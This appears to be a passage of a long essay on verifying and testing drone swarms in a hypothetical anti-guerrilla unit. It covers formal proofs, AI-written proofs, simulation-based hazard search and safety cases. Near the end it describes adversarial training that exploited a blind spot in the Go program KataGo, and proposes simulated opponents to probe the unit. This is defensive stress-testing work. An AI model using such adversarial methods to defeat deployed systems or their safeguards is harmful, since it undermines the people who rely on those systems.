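The number of possible states of a swarm grows exponentially with the number of drones, a problem engineers call state explosion. A computer checking a billion states every second would need about 32 trillion years to check 10^30 of them. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a review of research on drones that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that state explosion complicates the verification of swarms, and that proving each drone safe alone is necessary but not sufficient.

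Model checkers can handle some systems with very large numbers of states by representing a huge set of states with a single formula. By 1990, researchers had used this technique on systems with more than 10²⁰ states. It works well on regular structures, such as rows of identical circuits, but a group of ten dissimilar machines from different makers is much less regular.

### Ways round the explosion

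Abstraction replaces a detailed model with a simpler one. If an engineer describes each of the ten members by four states, such as idle, assigned, ready to fire and out of contact, the unit has 4¹⁰ states, or about a million. A result proved for the simpler model applies to the real unit only if that model allows everything the unit could do.

A model of the culvert might treat the road as empty until somebody reports a vehicle. The checker would then approve the strike even if the minibus was already on the road but not yet reported. A sounder model lets a vehicle arrive at any moment, but then the checker will warn that almost any strike on the road could hit someone. Engineers have to add detail, such as the age of the last image, until only the real warnings remain.

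In a compositional proof, engineers prove separately that each member meets its guarantee as long as the others meet theirs, then prove that the guarantees together are enough to meet the system's requirements. For ten members with 1,000 states each, they have to check about 10,000 states and then combine the results.

That last step can fail when all the others succeed. Suppose the owners prove that the scouts report every person they see within ten seconds, that the search agent passes each report on within five, and that the link delivers it within another five. The battery's information is then at most 20 seconds old when it fires, and the shell flies for 25 seconds more. In those 45 seconds, people can travel

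1.4 × 45 = 63 metres on foot, or
15 × 45 = 675 metres by car.

A 500-metre safety distance is therefore more than enough for walkers but too short for cars, even though every owner has a valid proof. The guarantees also don't cover people the scouts never see.

Hardware engineers already use a similar step-by-step approach on single components. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that a processor performs the same memory operations as its specification for any stream of instructions. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge proved simple properties first, then used them to prove more complex ones. The proof holds for all possible executions, whereas the more common "bounded" proofs cover only a limited number of steps.

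Runtime monitoring avoids the state-space explosion by checking only what the system is doing now. A policy checker inside the battery is one such monitor. A monitor works only if it receives the relevant facts, can react in time, and has a safe action to fall back on.

Reachability analysis can rule out some collisions between drones by calculating how far each could travel in a given time. If scouts fly at no more than 20 metres per second, each can travel at most 60 metres in three seconds, so two scouts more than 120 metres apart cannot collide in that time, whatever their software does. If they come closer, a monitor can order one to turn away. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) develops this method for small commercial drones that check for collisions among themselves. The work included 140 outdoor flights in six swarm deployments.

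Accidents like the one at the culvert are harder to monitor. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026), a study of surveillance swarms that use language models, argues that a violation can be spread across several platforms, so no single agent's view is enough to detect it. At the culvert, a monitor would have had to combine information about the commander's approval, Scout 2's departure and the battery's delay. Messages from all three would have had to reach it in time, but a monitor may be needed because messages don't always arrive in time.

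### What engineers have verified

Much of the published work concerns decisions and protocols, which are easier to state mathematically than what a camera sees. In 2011 Matt Webster, Michael Fisher and colleagues modelled the control software of an unmanned aircraft and checked it against some of Britain's Rules of the Air. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025), a structured survey, cites their paper. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) describes other researchers' verification of protocols for vehicle platoons, in which lorries or cars drive close together under automatic control. Amazon Web Services has used the specification language TLA+ to check how its DynamoDB database copies data and copes with faults. These issues are similar to the example unit's problem with two copies of one picture.

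*Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (2025) models three drones that attack one target under ground control. Its basic statements record whether each drone has received the attack command and whether it has struck the target. An engineer can use statements like these to check that no drone attacks without an order, but not to establish that the target is legitimate.

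Verifying a model also does not show that the real software behaves like the model. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) calls this an open question and warns against representing robots as points without size. Field evidence is also scarce. The researchers who ran the 140 drone flights surveyed 330 papers on swarms and found that only 8 per cent reported outdoor experiments, and only 1 per cent, or about three papers, reported outdoor experiments with more than three aircraft.

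Learned components are harder to verify because nobody wrote down the rules they follow. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a program that can prove properties of small neural networks. They applied it to an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones, whose networks took in a few measurements such as distance, direction and speed. They could use those measurements to state what the networks should do, and they proved several properties.

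Nobody has a mathematical definition of which pixel patterns show a rifle, so engineers cannot prove that a network detects rifles in video correctly. They can instead prove that small changes to an image won't change the label the network assigns to it. If the network mistakes a bundle of poles for rifles, such a proof shows only that it will make the same mistake on slightly different images.

### When the goals and surroundings change

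Edmonds and Bryson make a practical argument that doesn't depend on their theorems. They describe a strategy in which engineers agree on goals, write a specification that would achieve them, and build a system that meets it. This works well in simple, stable settings but less well in "messy" ones, which change unpredictably, serve several purposes, are open to outsiders and have no single designer.

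Introducing a system can make its goals outdated. For example, software that identifies fraud almost inevitably changes the kind of fraud that people attempt. Guerrillas in the valley will likewise adapt to whatever rules the unit follows. Headquarters may also change the unit's goal from hunting guerrillas to guarding the market.

They also point out a dilemma about how detailed a specification should be. "Protect the villagers" expresses the goal, but nobody can prove that a program achieves it. "Do not fire within 500 metres of a recent report" is precise enough for such a proof, but it doesn't protect a family asleep in a farmhouse after the report has expired. Adding intermediate levels of detail doesn't remove the gap, because each step between levels may introduce a mistake.

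Edmonds and Bryson admit that the "pure design approach" they attack is a straw man, since nobody builds a serious system by specification alone. They cite an adage that programming is 10 per cent design and implementation and 90 per cent debugging. In their view, research on agents had concentrated on the 10 per cent, and they want to shift the balance towards debugging.

They recommend treating a design as a hypothesis about how the system will behave. Anyone who publishes code for reuse should attach testable hypotheses to it, each with a record of the conditions tested, the number of runs and the statistical significance of the results. Other people can add tests or try to disprove the hypotheses, and builders can avoid code whose important properties nobody has tested. For Scout 1, a hypothesis might be that its software finds a walking adult on open ground within 60 seconds in 95 per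 cent of daylight searches. A buyer who wanted to use it at night would see that the record contained no night trials.

They also favour redundancy, provided that the duplicate parts work in different ways. They favour adaptability too, but accept that an agent able to handle unexpected situations may also act unpredictably and endanger nearby soldiers.

Jochen Fromm, a researcher at Kassel University, largely agreed with them, but argued in *On Engineering and Emergence* that experiment alone is not enough either. There are too many possible systems to try, so engineers need a formal element to keep the search focused on the requirements. Edmonds did not reject logic itself, but in *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful* he complained that many researchers on agents used logics without time or numbers, which almost every real system involves. Later work has partly addressed this problem.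 For example, researchers now plan drone missions in Signal Temporal Logic, which can express deadlines and measured distances.

Messy settings cause trouble for experiments too. A trial of Scout 1 last spring is evidence of how guerrillas moved then, and they may have changed their habits since. To write a proof, engineers must at least state some of the assumptions it depends on, and they can then watch for signs that one has stopped being true. The practical argument is therefore a reason to use both methods and to keep repeating the experiments, many of which engineers can run in simulation.

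### Proofs written by AI

For decades, the labor required was the main practical obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of code, took some 20 person-years. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that AI would change this, because a language model can safely make mistakes when it writes proofs. A small, trusted program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model tries again.

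Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the company's Claude models proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

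The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes, but can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The team restated the expected result of each test as a claim that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points (the places where the tests feed in data), and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

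The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time. They assume a fixed amount of memory and use a mathematical model of one type of chip and of Linux. They don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries. The example unit is a different kind of problem because its nine members act at once and depend on radio links that may fail.

A correct proof about one piece of software does not rule out bugs in the other software it depends on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, written in the proof language Lean. The verified code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to results quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The tests found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software on which the program runs. The equivalent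 for the armed drone would be a verified policy checker on top of an unverified radio driver.

As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification accounts for more of the difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes an experiment that measured the effect of supplying a specification. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs in which software broke one of its own rules. The model found all 21 by writing informal proofs when researchers supplied the rule, but found eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

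Models are getting better at inferring such rules. In a different method, an agent reviews the code without being told the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs this way, and the much newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of that gain may come from memory, because newer models recognised many of the older bugs. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none and Mythos 5.2 found five.

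AI-written specifications can also be wrong in ways that a proof checker won't detect. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked an AI tool to translate the false statement "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) into Lean. The tool declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false statement became provable. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, also cite a benchmark in which leading models wrote formal descriptions of real software. Nearly all of the descriptions had valid syntax, but they matched the code's behaviour only about 46 per cent of the time.

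### A verified drone and an unverified target

Edmonds and Bryson concluded that attempts to mechanise programming formally were "doomed to fail except in the simplest of cases". AI-written proofs have made that conclusion much too strong. In weeks, Claude verified code from more than a hundred libraries, including compression and image libraries, which aren't simple. The theorems still hold, but they never implied that useful proofs had to be rare. Claude and Rocq together are not a universal checker, and Anthropic published specifications for some programs that it could not prove.

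The practical argument survives much better. Suppose that the armed drone's maker uses AI to prove, for every possible input, that

if the drone fires at a person, then that person has the label "guerrilla", the approval is still valid, and the drone has no recent report of civilians nearby.

The people of the valley need something else:

if the drone fires at a person, then that person is a guerrilla.

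The maker could derive the second statement from the first only by showing that everyone labeled "guerrilla" is a guerrilla. In the example district, about two in three of the people the classifier flags are civilians, so the drone could follow its rule perfectly and still target a civilian. The maker could add the missing step to the proof as an assumption, and the checker would accept it, just as it would accept the false arithmetic, but only evidence from the district can show how often the label is right.

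If a proof takes days instead of years, the maker can repeat it after every software update. But when guerrillas change their habits or families flee their homes, the software's labels become less reliable even though the software and its proof have not changed.

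## Searching for hazards by simulation

Simulation can reveal accidents that a proof would miss because nobody had written a requirement to rule them out. However, it covers only the cases that engineers run, whereas a proof that a model meets a requirement covers every case in the model. Edmonds and Bryson wanted more experiments on multi-agent systems, and from 2005 the York group worked out how to run such experiments on a military network without endangering anyone.

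### How the York method works

Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly set out the method in the 2006 volume edited by Górski. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly described a later version in 2008, in the volume edited by Stepney and colleagues. The analysts start from an architectural description of the network, in a notation such as MODAF, the British Ministry of Defence's standard. For the example unit, the description would show who reports to whom, which orders travel over which links, and what procedure leads from a sighting to a shot.

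The analysts then name the accidents that concern them, such as shells hitting civilians or the two scouts colliding, and choose the missions to simulate. They recheck this list at every stage of modelling, because details are easily lost between the written description and the working program. For example, if the simulated shells have no flight time, no run can show people walking into their path.

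After listing the deviations that might occur, the analysts build a multi-agent simulation, in which separate software represents each member of the unit, including its physical abilities and rules of behaviour. The behaviour of the unit as a whole results from how the members interact and is not programmed directly. A model for hazard analysis has to contain individual radio messages so that analysts can delay or lose them, whereas a model built to measure performance might treat a radio link as a single number, such as the share of messages that arrive.

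The analysts run the simulation with different combinations of deviations and log every event. The logs are too long to read, so the analysts use a machine-learning program to search for rules that link deviations to accidents, and another program to trace what led to a particular accident. Engineers then judge whether the accident could really happen. If it could, they change the equipment, the procedures or the safety policy and run the simulation again.

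### Guide words

Chemical engineers have long searched for hazards with a method called HAZOP (hazard and operability study). A team takes each pipe in a plant and asks what would happen if there were no flow, more flow or reverse flow. The words "no", "more" and "reverse" are guide words, which prompt people to consider faults they might otherwise overlook.

The 2006 study combined guide words from HAZOP with those from a similar method for computer systems, and applied them to the channels through which members affect one another. A channel can be a radio link, but it can also be a piece of airspace that two aircraft share. This is how the seven words would apply to the link that carries the commander's approvals in the example unit:

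| Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|
| Omission | The approval never arrives |
| Commission | An approval arrives for a target that the commander refused |
| Early | The approval arrives while the scout is still on its way to check the target |
| Late | The approval arrives after the mortar team has left |
| Too much | The approval lasts 150 minutes instead of 15 |
| Too little | The approval lapses before the battery can fire |
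| Conflicting | An approval and a cancellation for the same target arrive together |

Some of these deviations only let guerrillas escape. Others are dangerous only in certain circumstances, which is why the analysts need to run them.

The later version applies five guide words to a six-part model of an agent. This gives up to 30 prompts for each member, or up to 270 for the nine members of the example unit. Looking inside the agent matters because a message can arrive correctly and still have the wrong effect. For example, a command agent might record that market day has moved but keep the old no-fire hours.

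Analysts who use guide words still need expertise. In *An investigation into hazard-centric analysis of complex autonomous systems*, Downes (2013) showed specialists the output of a system model and used a questionnaire to ask them about its behaviour. Downes concluded that the quality of the analysis depended on the specialists' experience, and proposed supplementing their judgement with probabilities from repeated simulations.

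### Results of the anti-guerrilla case study

The 2006 trial used York's imaginary unit of drones, guns and helicopters. The analysts defined 18 deviations, each a particular failure of one machine, such as drone 4 losing its radio. Each failure could be present or absent, so there were 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) combinations.

The analysts ran the full set of simulations and, by studying the results by hand, identified three hazards: friendly forces within the field of fire of an inaccurate gun, a drone in shared airspace that couldn't detect other aircraft, and a helicopter flying within range of a strong enemy position. They then gave the learning program only the first 8,000 runs, because a full set would be impractical for a larger network, and checked whether it would find rules corresponding to the same three hazards.

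The program built decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions chosen to separate the runs that ended in a given accident from those that didn't. The tree for a collision between drones 1 and 4 had only one question, whether drone 4 had lost its ability to sense other aircraft, and the two collided in the runs where it had.

For each kind of accident, the program learned from the runs with that accident and the 192 runs with no accident. The last column below, calculated from those counts, gives the score of a program that ignores the deviations and always guesses the more common outcome.

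| Accident | Runs containing it | Rules in the tree | Accuracy of the tree | Accuracy of always guessing the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy fire hits a helicopter (four trees, one per helicopter) | 6,657 to 6,966 | 42 to 56 | 96.7 to 99.3% | 97% |
| Friendly shells hit helicopter 1 | 14 | 5 | 99.5% | 93% |
| Friendly shells hit helicopter 3 | 14 | 5 | 99.5% | 93% |
| Drones 1 and 4 collide | 2,048 | 2 | 100% | 91% |
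| Drones 3 and 4 collide | 3,904 | 2 | 100% | 95% |

The trees contained at least one rule for each of the three hazards, as Alexander and colleagues had predicted. But the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because they come from the same runs the program learned from, and one of the four trees for enemy fire did slightly worse than always guessing "accident". The program also discarded every run that ended only in some other accident, so nobody tested the rules on those runs.

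Accidents occurred in all but 192 of the 8,000 runs, so either the imaginary unit was extremely fragile or the simulation produced accidents too easily. The results also don't show that trying combinations of failures was necessary. According to the learned rules, a single failure was enough to cause each of the eight accidents, so an analyst who simulated one failure at a time might have found them all. The advantage over paper methods was probably that the simulation worked out how one failure would affect the other machines.

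### From a rule to a cause

The rule for friendly shells hitting helicopter 1 shows how odd such effects can be. The accident occurred when drone 4 had lost its radio and gun 3 was either accurate or scattering its shells widely, but not when drone 2 had lost its radio too.

The analysts watched some of these runs to find out why. Without drone 4's reports, the unit detected the enemy positions in a different order, which changed the order in which the guns fired at them and the helicopters flew to them. A helicopter could then land where shells were still falling. When drone 2 also went silent, the order changed again and helicopters no longer landed where shells were falling.

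The analysts thought such a coincidence was more likely outside the simulation than it seemed, because the guns and helicopters were all heading for the same few places at about the same time. Drone 4's search path covered many of the enemy positions, so they suggested dividing the search more evenly, perhaps with an extra drone. An engineer could also have protected the helicopters, whatever the order of events, by forbidding them to land near a position until the guns reported that they had stopped firing.

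The later version partly automates this work with a tool by the computer scientists Lam and Barber. Analysts tell the tool which kinds of event can cause which others. The tool then works backwards through the log from an event they want to understand and draws a graph of its causes, back to the start of the run or to something outside the network.

For the culvert strike, such a graph might run from the shells to the battery's order, then to the commander's approval and Scout 2's images of the mortar team. It might not include Scout 2's departure, because that didn't cause anyone to fire. The danger came from a missing check, which a log of events would not contain. Engineers could address this by having the simulation also record every moment when an approval is in force for a place that no camera is watching.

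### Which combinations to run

Suppose that the analysts of the example unit settle on 30 deviations. There are then

2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824 combinations.

At one second each, these combinations would take 34 years to run, so the York group estimated how likely each one was and skipped the least likely. They took their cut-off from the nuclear industry, where analysts don't study a failure further if its probability is below 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, or about 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

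Suppose that each deviation has a probability of 10⁻³ per run, that all are independent, and that the analysts drop every combination below 10⁻⁷. A given pair then has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and stays in, while a given set of three has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and drops out. The remaining runs are

1 with no deviation + 30 with one + 435 with two = 466.

The computer needs less than eight minutes instead of 34 years, but the analysts will miss every accident that needs three deviations. There are 4,060 possible sets of three. Each is very unlikely, but the chance that some set of three occurs in a given run is about

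4,060 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶,

or 40 times the cut-off. If many of those sets led to accidents, the analysts would have discarded a risk well above the level that they had decided to study.

This calculation also compares a probability per run with a limit per year. If the unit carries out 300 missions a year, a given set of three deviations has a yearly probability of 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is above the limit. Sets of three must then be included, which brings the total to 4,526 runs. The 2006 study took a similar shortcut by comparing the probability of a failure in one mission with the hourly figure of 10⁻¹¹. There the cut-off only removed rules that the program had already learned, but in the later version it determines which runs take place, so an error in the estimate can prevent an accident from ever being simulated.

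### One jammer, many deviations

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the deviations are independent. Suppose Scout 1, Scout 2 and the armed drone each lose their radio link on one mission in 1,000. If the losses are independent, all three lose their links on the same mission once in a billion missions.

If half of these losses come from a jammer that guerrillas switch on during one mission in 2,000, and it cuts all three links, the chance of losing all three is about 1 in 2,000. That is 500,000 times the figure that the analysts used to drop the combination. Each link's failure rate is the same as before, so tests of the individual radios would not reveal the mistake. Guerrillas will also probably time the jamming for an attack, when the unit most needs its links.

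Alexander and colleagues called their own assumption of independence naive, and noted that apparently independent failures in such networks often have common causes. One failure can also cause another or, as with drone 2's radio, cancel its effect.

Analysts can deal with a known common cause by adding it to the list of deviations. Adding the jammer as a thirty-first deviation that cuts all three links raises the number of runs from 466 to only 497, with the same cut-off. The extra runs cover the jammer alone and with each of the other deviations. Analysts need to add mountains, dust storms and faulty software updates in the same way. The simulation still leaves out any common cause that nobody has thought of.

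### The gap between the simulation and the valley

The York researchers' main doubt was about completeness, which depends partly on whether the analysis finds every hazard in the simulated network. The culvert accident needs no deviation, so it belongs to the one run in which everything works. But if the necessary circumstances coincide on only one evening in 200, a single run will almost certainly miss it. The analysts would need to simulate about 600 ordinary evenings to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

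The search also depends on whether the simulation contains the real network's hazards. *Capturing Deviations From Design Intent* (2015) argues that a simulation can't reveal new hazards if its builders have to foresee each one and program the abnormal behaviour that goes with it. The paper proposes taking what each part of the design is meant to do and varying it systematically, much as guide words do. This helps with machines, whose designers have written down what they are for, but the villagers have no design to start from.

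Blom, Stroeve and Bosse (2013), in *Modelling of potential hazards in agent-based safety risk analysis*, measured one side of this gap for air traffic. They started with 525 general types of hazard, distilled from more than 4,000 that pilots, controllers and other experts had suggested since 1995, and tested whether an agent-based model could represent each one in a random half. With the 13 modelling techniques already used in their safety studies, they could represent 58 per cent of the sampled hazards well and could not represent 30 per cent at all. Adding 25 more techniques raised the first figure to 92 per cent and reduced the second to less than 3 per cent.

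The technique that covered the most hazards (41 per cent) came from research on multi-agent systems and gives each simulated agent its own beliefs about the state and intentions of the others. In York's 2006 model, the whole unit shared one picture, so it can't reproduce the strike on the farm building, in which one command agent had received the cancellation and the other hadn't.

The study by Blom and colleagues is encouraging, but its analysts reasoned about what a model could represent, without building and running one for each hazard. Experts also suggested the hazards, so the 92 per cent figure excludes hazards that no expert has imagined.

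Some hazards come from false assumptions about a system's surroundings. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining hazard analysis, formal models and simulation to look for accidents that such assumptions could cause. The idea has been illustrated only on a car's door-locking system, which is very different from an anti-guerrilla system operating in a valley with two villages.

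A more detailed simulation isn't necessarily more accurate. Engineers know a vehicle's weight and engine power, but they know much less about how its software faults and worn parts will behave after years of use. Anyone analysing a network on paper also lacks this knowledge, but a person can notice that an assumption makes no sense and adjust it, while a simulation applies it in every run.

### False reassurance and the York reply

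The York researchers also worried that a detailed model with an attractive animation could convince engineers that a network is safe because they have watched it work. If the simulated villagers never leave their houses after dark, a thousand simulated nights without harm are no evidence that the network would be safe on a market evening.

Engineers can also trust a trace of causes too easily. If the graph shows a clear path from a broken radio to a damaged helicopter, they may fix the radio and stop looking, although a change in the weather or a slow gun crew could have produced the same dangerous order of events. One precaution would be to repair the supposed cause in the simulation, rerun it with varied timings, and see whether the accident still happens.

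They replied that the method is useful if it finds one hazard that other means have missed. False alarms and omissions are acceptable because the method only suggests hazards, which engineers then investigate by conventional analysis. This fits what researchers at the American think tank RAND called "weak prediction", in which a surprising result is a hypothesis to test by other means.

The reply justifies using simulation to look for hazards, but not treating an empty result as evidence of safety. The justification also depends on how much work the search takes, as the researchers acknowledged. If one suspected hazard in 40 is real and each takes two days to investigate, finding a real one takes 80 working days on average. That may be worthwhile for a hazard that would kill a busload of people, but experienced soldiers might find several hazards if they spent the same 80 days walking through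 the procedures.

To show that other methods would have missed a hazard, analysts have to try those methods. The 2006 trial could not show this, because the analysts had identified all three hazards before the learning program started. By 2008 the group had applied the method to two case studies, one hypothetical and one from industry, and reported that it had found some interesting hazards. They still wanted to see it work in a real development project.

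### Evolving dangerous encounters

A list of deviations suits questions with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a radio works. But the danger of a collision between two drones depends on quantities such as their positions, speeds and headings. Suppose five numbers describe each drone at the start of an encounter, and each number can take 20 values. There are then 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, possible encounters. Simulating them all at a thousand runs a second would take more than 300 years.

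Evolutionary search tries a small fraction of the possible encounters. It first simulates a few hundred at random and scores each by how close the drones came to each other. It then keeps the closest encounters, combines and slightly alters them to make a new set, and repeats the process for many generations, so that near misses guide the search towards collisions.

In September 2014, Xueyi Zou, Alexander and John McDermid applied evolutionary search to collision-avoidance software for drones. It found faults that random sampling took a long time to find. When they added errors to the drones' sensors, the search found further problems that random sampling missed.

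A simulation can produce dangerous encounters that would almost never happen in flight. In April 2016 the same three researchers published a method that searched for encounters both likely to reveal a fault and likely to occur. This is more flexible than a fixed cut-off, because engineers can see how much less likely encounters become as they become more dangerous, and decide where to stop.

York also applied the approach to air traffic control. The 23-month ASHiCS project set out to show that a search program could explore a simulation of air traffic and discover hazards without manual guidance. It also planned to produce a systematic way of measuring risk in a simulation. Collisions are too rare to guide the search on their own, so the risk score has to rise as a situation becomes more dangerous.

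For the example unit, a score might combine the distance from each shell to the nearest civilian with the time since a camera last saw the target. The score affects which hazards the search finds. If engineers scored only the distance between aircraft, the search could run for a year and still miss cases in which the unit shells a minibus.

### Covering situations

A search concentrates on the worst cases, so it can return hundreds of versions of the same accident and leave other parts of the valley untested. In a 2015 technical report, Alexander, Heather Hawkins and Drew Rae proposed measuring "situation coverage", the share of relevant kinds of situation that a set of tests includes.

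Suppose that the analysts distinguish three kinds of light, four kinds of place, five groups of people who might be present, and three states of the radio links. This gives

3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 situations.

If all 466 deviation runs are made on an empty road in daylight with good radio links, they cover one of the 180 situations. Making all 466 runs in every situation would take 83,880 runs, which is still practical.

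The measure shows which listed situations the tests have missed, such as a crowd at night. However, it gives every situation equal weight, and it depends on who wrote the categories. If the list of people includes farmers, shepherds and shoppers but no funeral procession, tests can reach 100 per cent coverage without including one.

Simulation of this kind has since become routine in engineering automated cars. Kaiser, Soden and colleagues (2025), in *An Agile Approach to Safety Cases for Autonomous Systems*, argue for a single digital workflow in which engineers design the car, analyse its hazards and simulate driving scenarios together. Car developers can compare simulated traffic with recordings of many ordinary journeys, an advantage that builders of an anti-guerrilla network lack.

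### Opponents that learn

The enemy in York's 2006 model stayed in fixed positions, but real guerrillas adapt. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, can produce a simulated opponent that also adapts.

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced a related technique, adaptive stress testing, in 2015. They tested a new collision-avoidance system for airliners by letting a program choose the disturbances in each simulated encounter, such as how the pilots responded. The program earned a reward for bringing the aircraft dangerously close and lost some of it for choosing unlikely disturbances, so it searched for the most probable route to an accident. It found sequences that ended in near collisions.

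In 2023 Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around an automated car, and recorded how much more often these moves occurred than in real traffic. Correcting for this difference let them estimate the car's real accident rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than by simulating normal driving. The correction requires data on how people normally drive. There is no comparable data on how guerrillas behave, so using simulated guerrillas trained the same way could show that an accident is possible, but not how often to expect it.

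A trained opponent can also find weaknesses in a system that has performed extremely well. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to play Go against KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it played badly enough to lose to human amateurs. It had found a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without correcting this weakness, because it never exploited the weakness in those games.

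An analyst could train a simulated guerrilla band in the same way and reward it for making the example unit shell civilians. The band might learn to recreate the culvert accident deliberately, by putting stones on the road to stop a minibus beside a recent mortar position. It might equally learn that the simulated drones can't see through one corner of the map because somebody entered the wrong height for a hill.

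Engineers can tell a real hazard from a simulation error by repeating the sequence in a field exercise, with actors in the minibus and no shells in the guns. If the battery again prepares to fire at the culvert, the hazard is real. If it doesn't, they have probably found an error in the simulation, and should correct it before relying on other runs that use the same part of the model.

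## Whether a safety case can be made

Somebody has to decide whether the example unit is safe enough before it may fire in the valley. The engineers can offer proofs about parts of it, results from thousands of simulated missions, a set of safety rules and records of exercises. A safety case is the argument that links this material to the decision.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "no shell lands more than 57 seconds after the commander last renewed the approval". The evidence might be a proof that the battery's timer works as designed, tests of the clocks, and measured flight times for the shells. The argument explains why this evidence is enough, because the approval period, the largest clock difference and the flight time add up to 57 seconds. If a later test finds two clocks ten seconds apart, a reader can trace which claims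 no longer hold.

Engineers usually start with the broad claim that the system is acceptably safe for its use and setting, then split it into smaller claims until evidence directly supports each claim at the lowest level. *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* (Inge, Gardner and Brooking, 2024) describes two common ways to draw the resulting argument: Goal Structuring Notation, which Hall-May and Kelly used for safety policies, and a simpler notation called Claims, Argument and Evidence.

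Nobody has a reliable way to calculate how strong the whole argument is. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, in the volume edited by Stepney and colleagues, discuss a scheme that gives each low-level claim an assurance level from 1 to 4 and uses these to set the levels of the claims above. Independent lines of support can raise a claim's level. But it is unclear what "level 2" means concretely, and an extra line of support sometimes adds less than engineers expect. In the example unit, the commander's review may add less to the classifier tests than expected, because the commander sees only the frames that the search agent selects.

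### Goal-based and prescriptive standards

A prescriptive standard, such as DO-178B for aircraft software, lists steps for the developer to follow. It may require code reviews or a set level of test coverage, and an assessor can easily check whether the developer did the work. Alexander and colleagues objected that following a process exactly gives no strong reason to believe the product is safe, and that a list written for older technology can rule out anything new.

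A goal-based standard sets the level of safety and leaves the developer to argue that the system reaches it. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) described a marked shift in Europe towards this approach, which moved responsibility back to developers and operators.

Britain's main example for military equipment is Defence Standard 00-056. Its current issue, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), lets contractors choose their methods of analysis but requires them to justify the choice in the safety case. Among other things, they must also keep a hazard log, hold regular audits and consider harm from normal functions. A contractor who looked only for broken parts in the example unit, and so missed the culvert accident, would not have complied.

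The ministry's policy is that risks to life must be tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". This usually means reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost. Contractors supply the evidence, but only named "accountable persons" may judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Inge and colleagues, two of whom work for the ministry's purchasing organisation, report that the freedom to choose methods makes the requirement ambiguous. Consultants with little access to the design often write the case after the product is finished. The result may be a long report on equipment that poses little danger, while accident investigators find that the case for a complex system overlooked something important.

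### A draft case for the example unit

In the simplest safety case structure that Alexander and colleagues describe, engineers argue that they have identified all the hazards, dealt with each one, and shown that the combined risk is acceptable. The draft below adds claims about operating limits. It assumes the unit has the main safeguards discussed so far, including approvals that expire, a fresh look before firing, and a policy checker in every weapon.

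| Claim | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have identified the hazards inside each machine | Makers' analyses, service records | Supportable |
| They have identified the hazards that arise between members | Guide words, simulation, walk-throughs with soldiers | Partly supportable |
| They have identified the hazards that villagers and guerrillas can create | Local knowledge, past incidents | Unsupported |
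| The risk of the scouts colliding is tolerable | Separate altitudes, a distance monitor, flight tests | Supportable |
| The risk of shelling people who enter an approved spot is tolerable | The fresh look, expiring approvals | Partly supportable |
| The risk of attacking a civilian labelled as a guerrilla is tolerable | Classifier trials, the commander's record with planted errors | Unsupported |
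| The combined risk is acceptable | A sum over all the hazards | Unsupported |
| Engineers know the unit's operating limits | Trials in different light, weather and radio conditions | Partly supportable |
| The unit stays within those limits | Locks in the weapons, records of exercises | Partly supportable |

The claim that no hazard has been missed is hard to support because it concerns hazards nobody has thought of. Alexander and colleagues argue that a developer can't support it just by citing how hard it looked. They conclude that confidence has to come from a theory of when an analysis can reasonably count as complete. Engineers have such theories for familiar machines, but they have no such theory for how two villages will behave during a guerrilla war.

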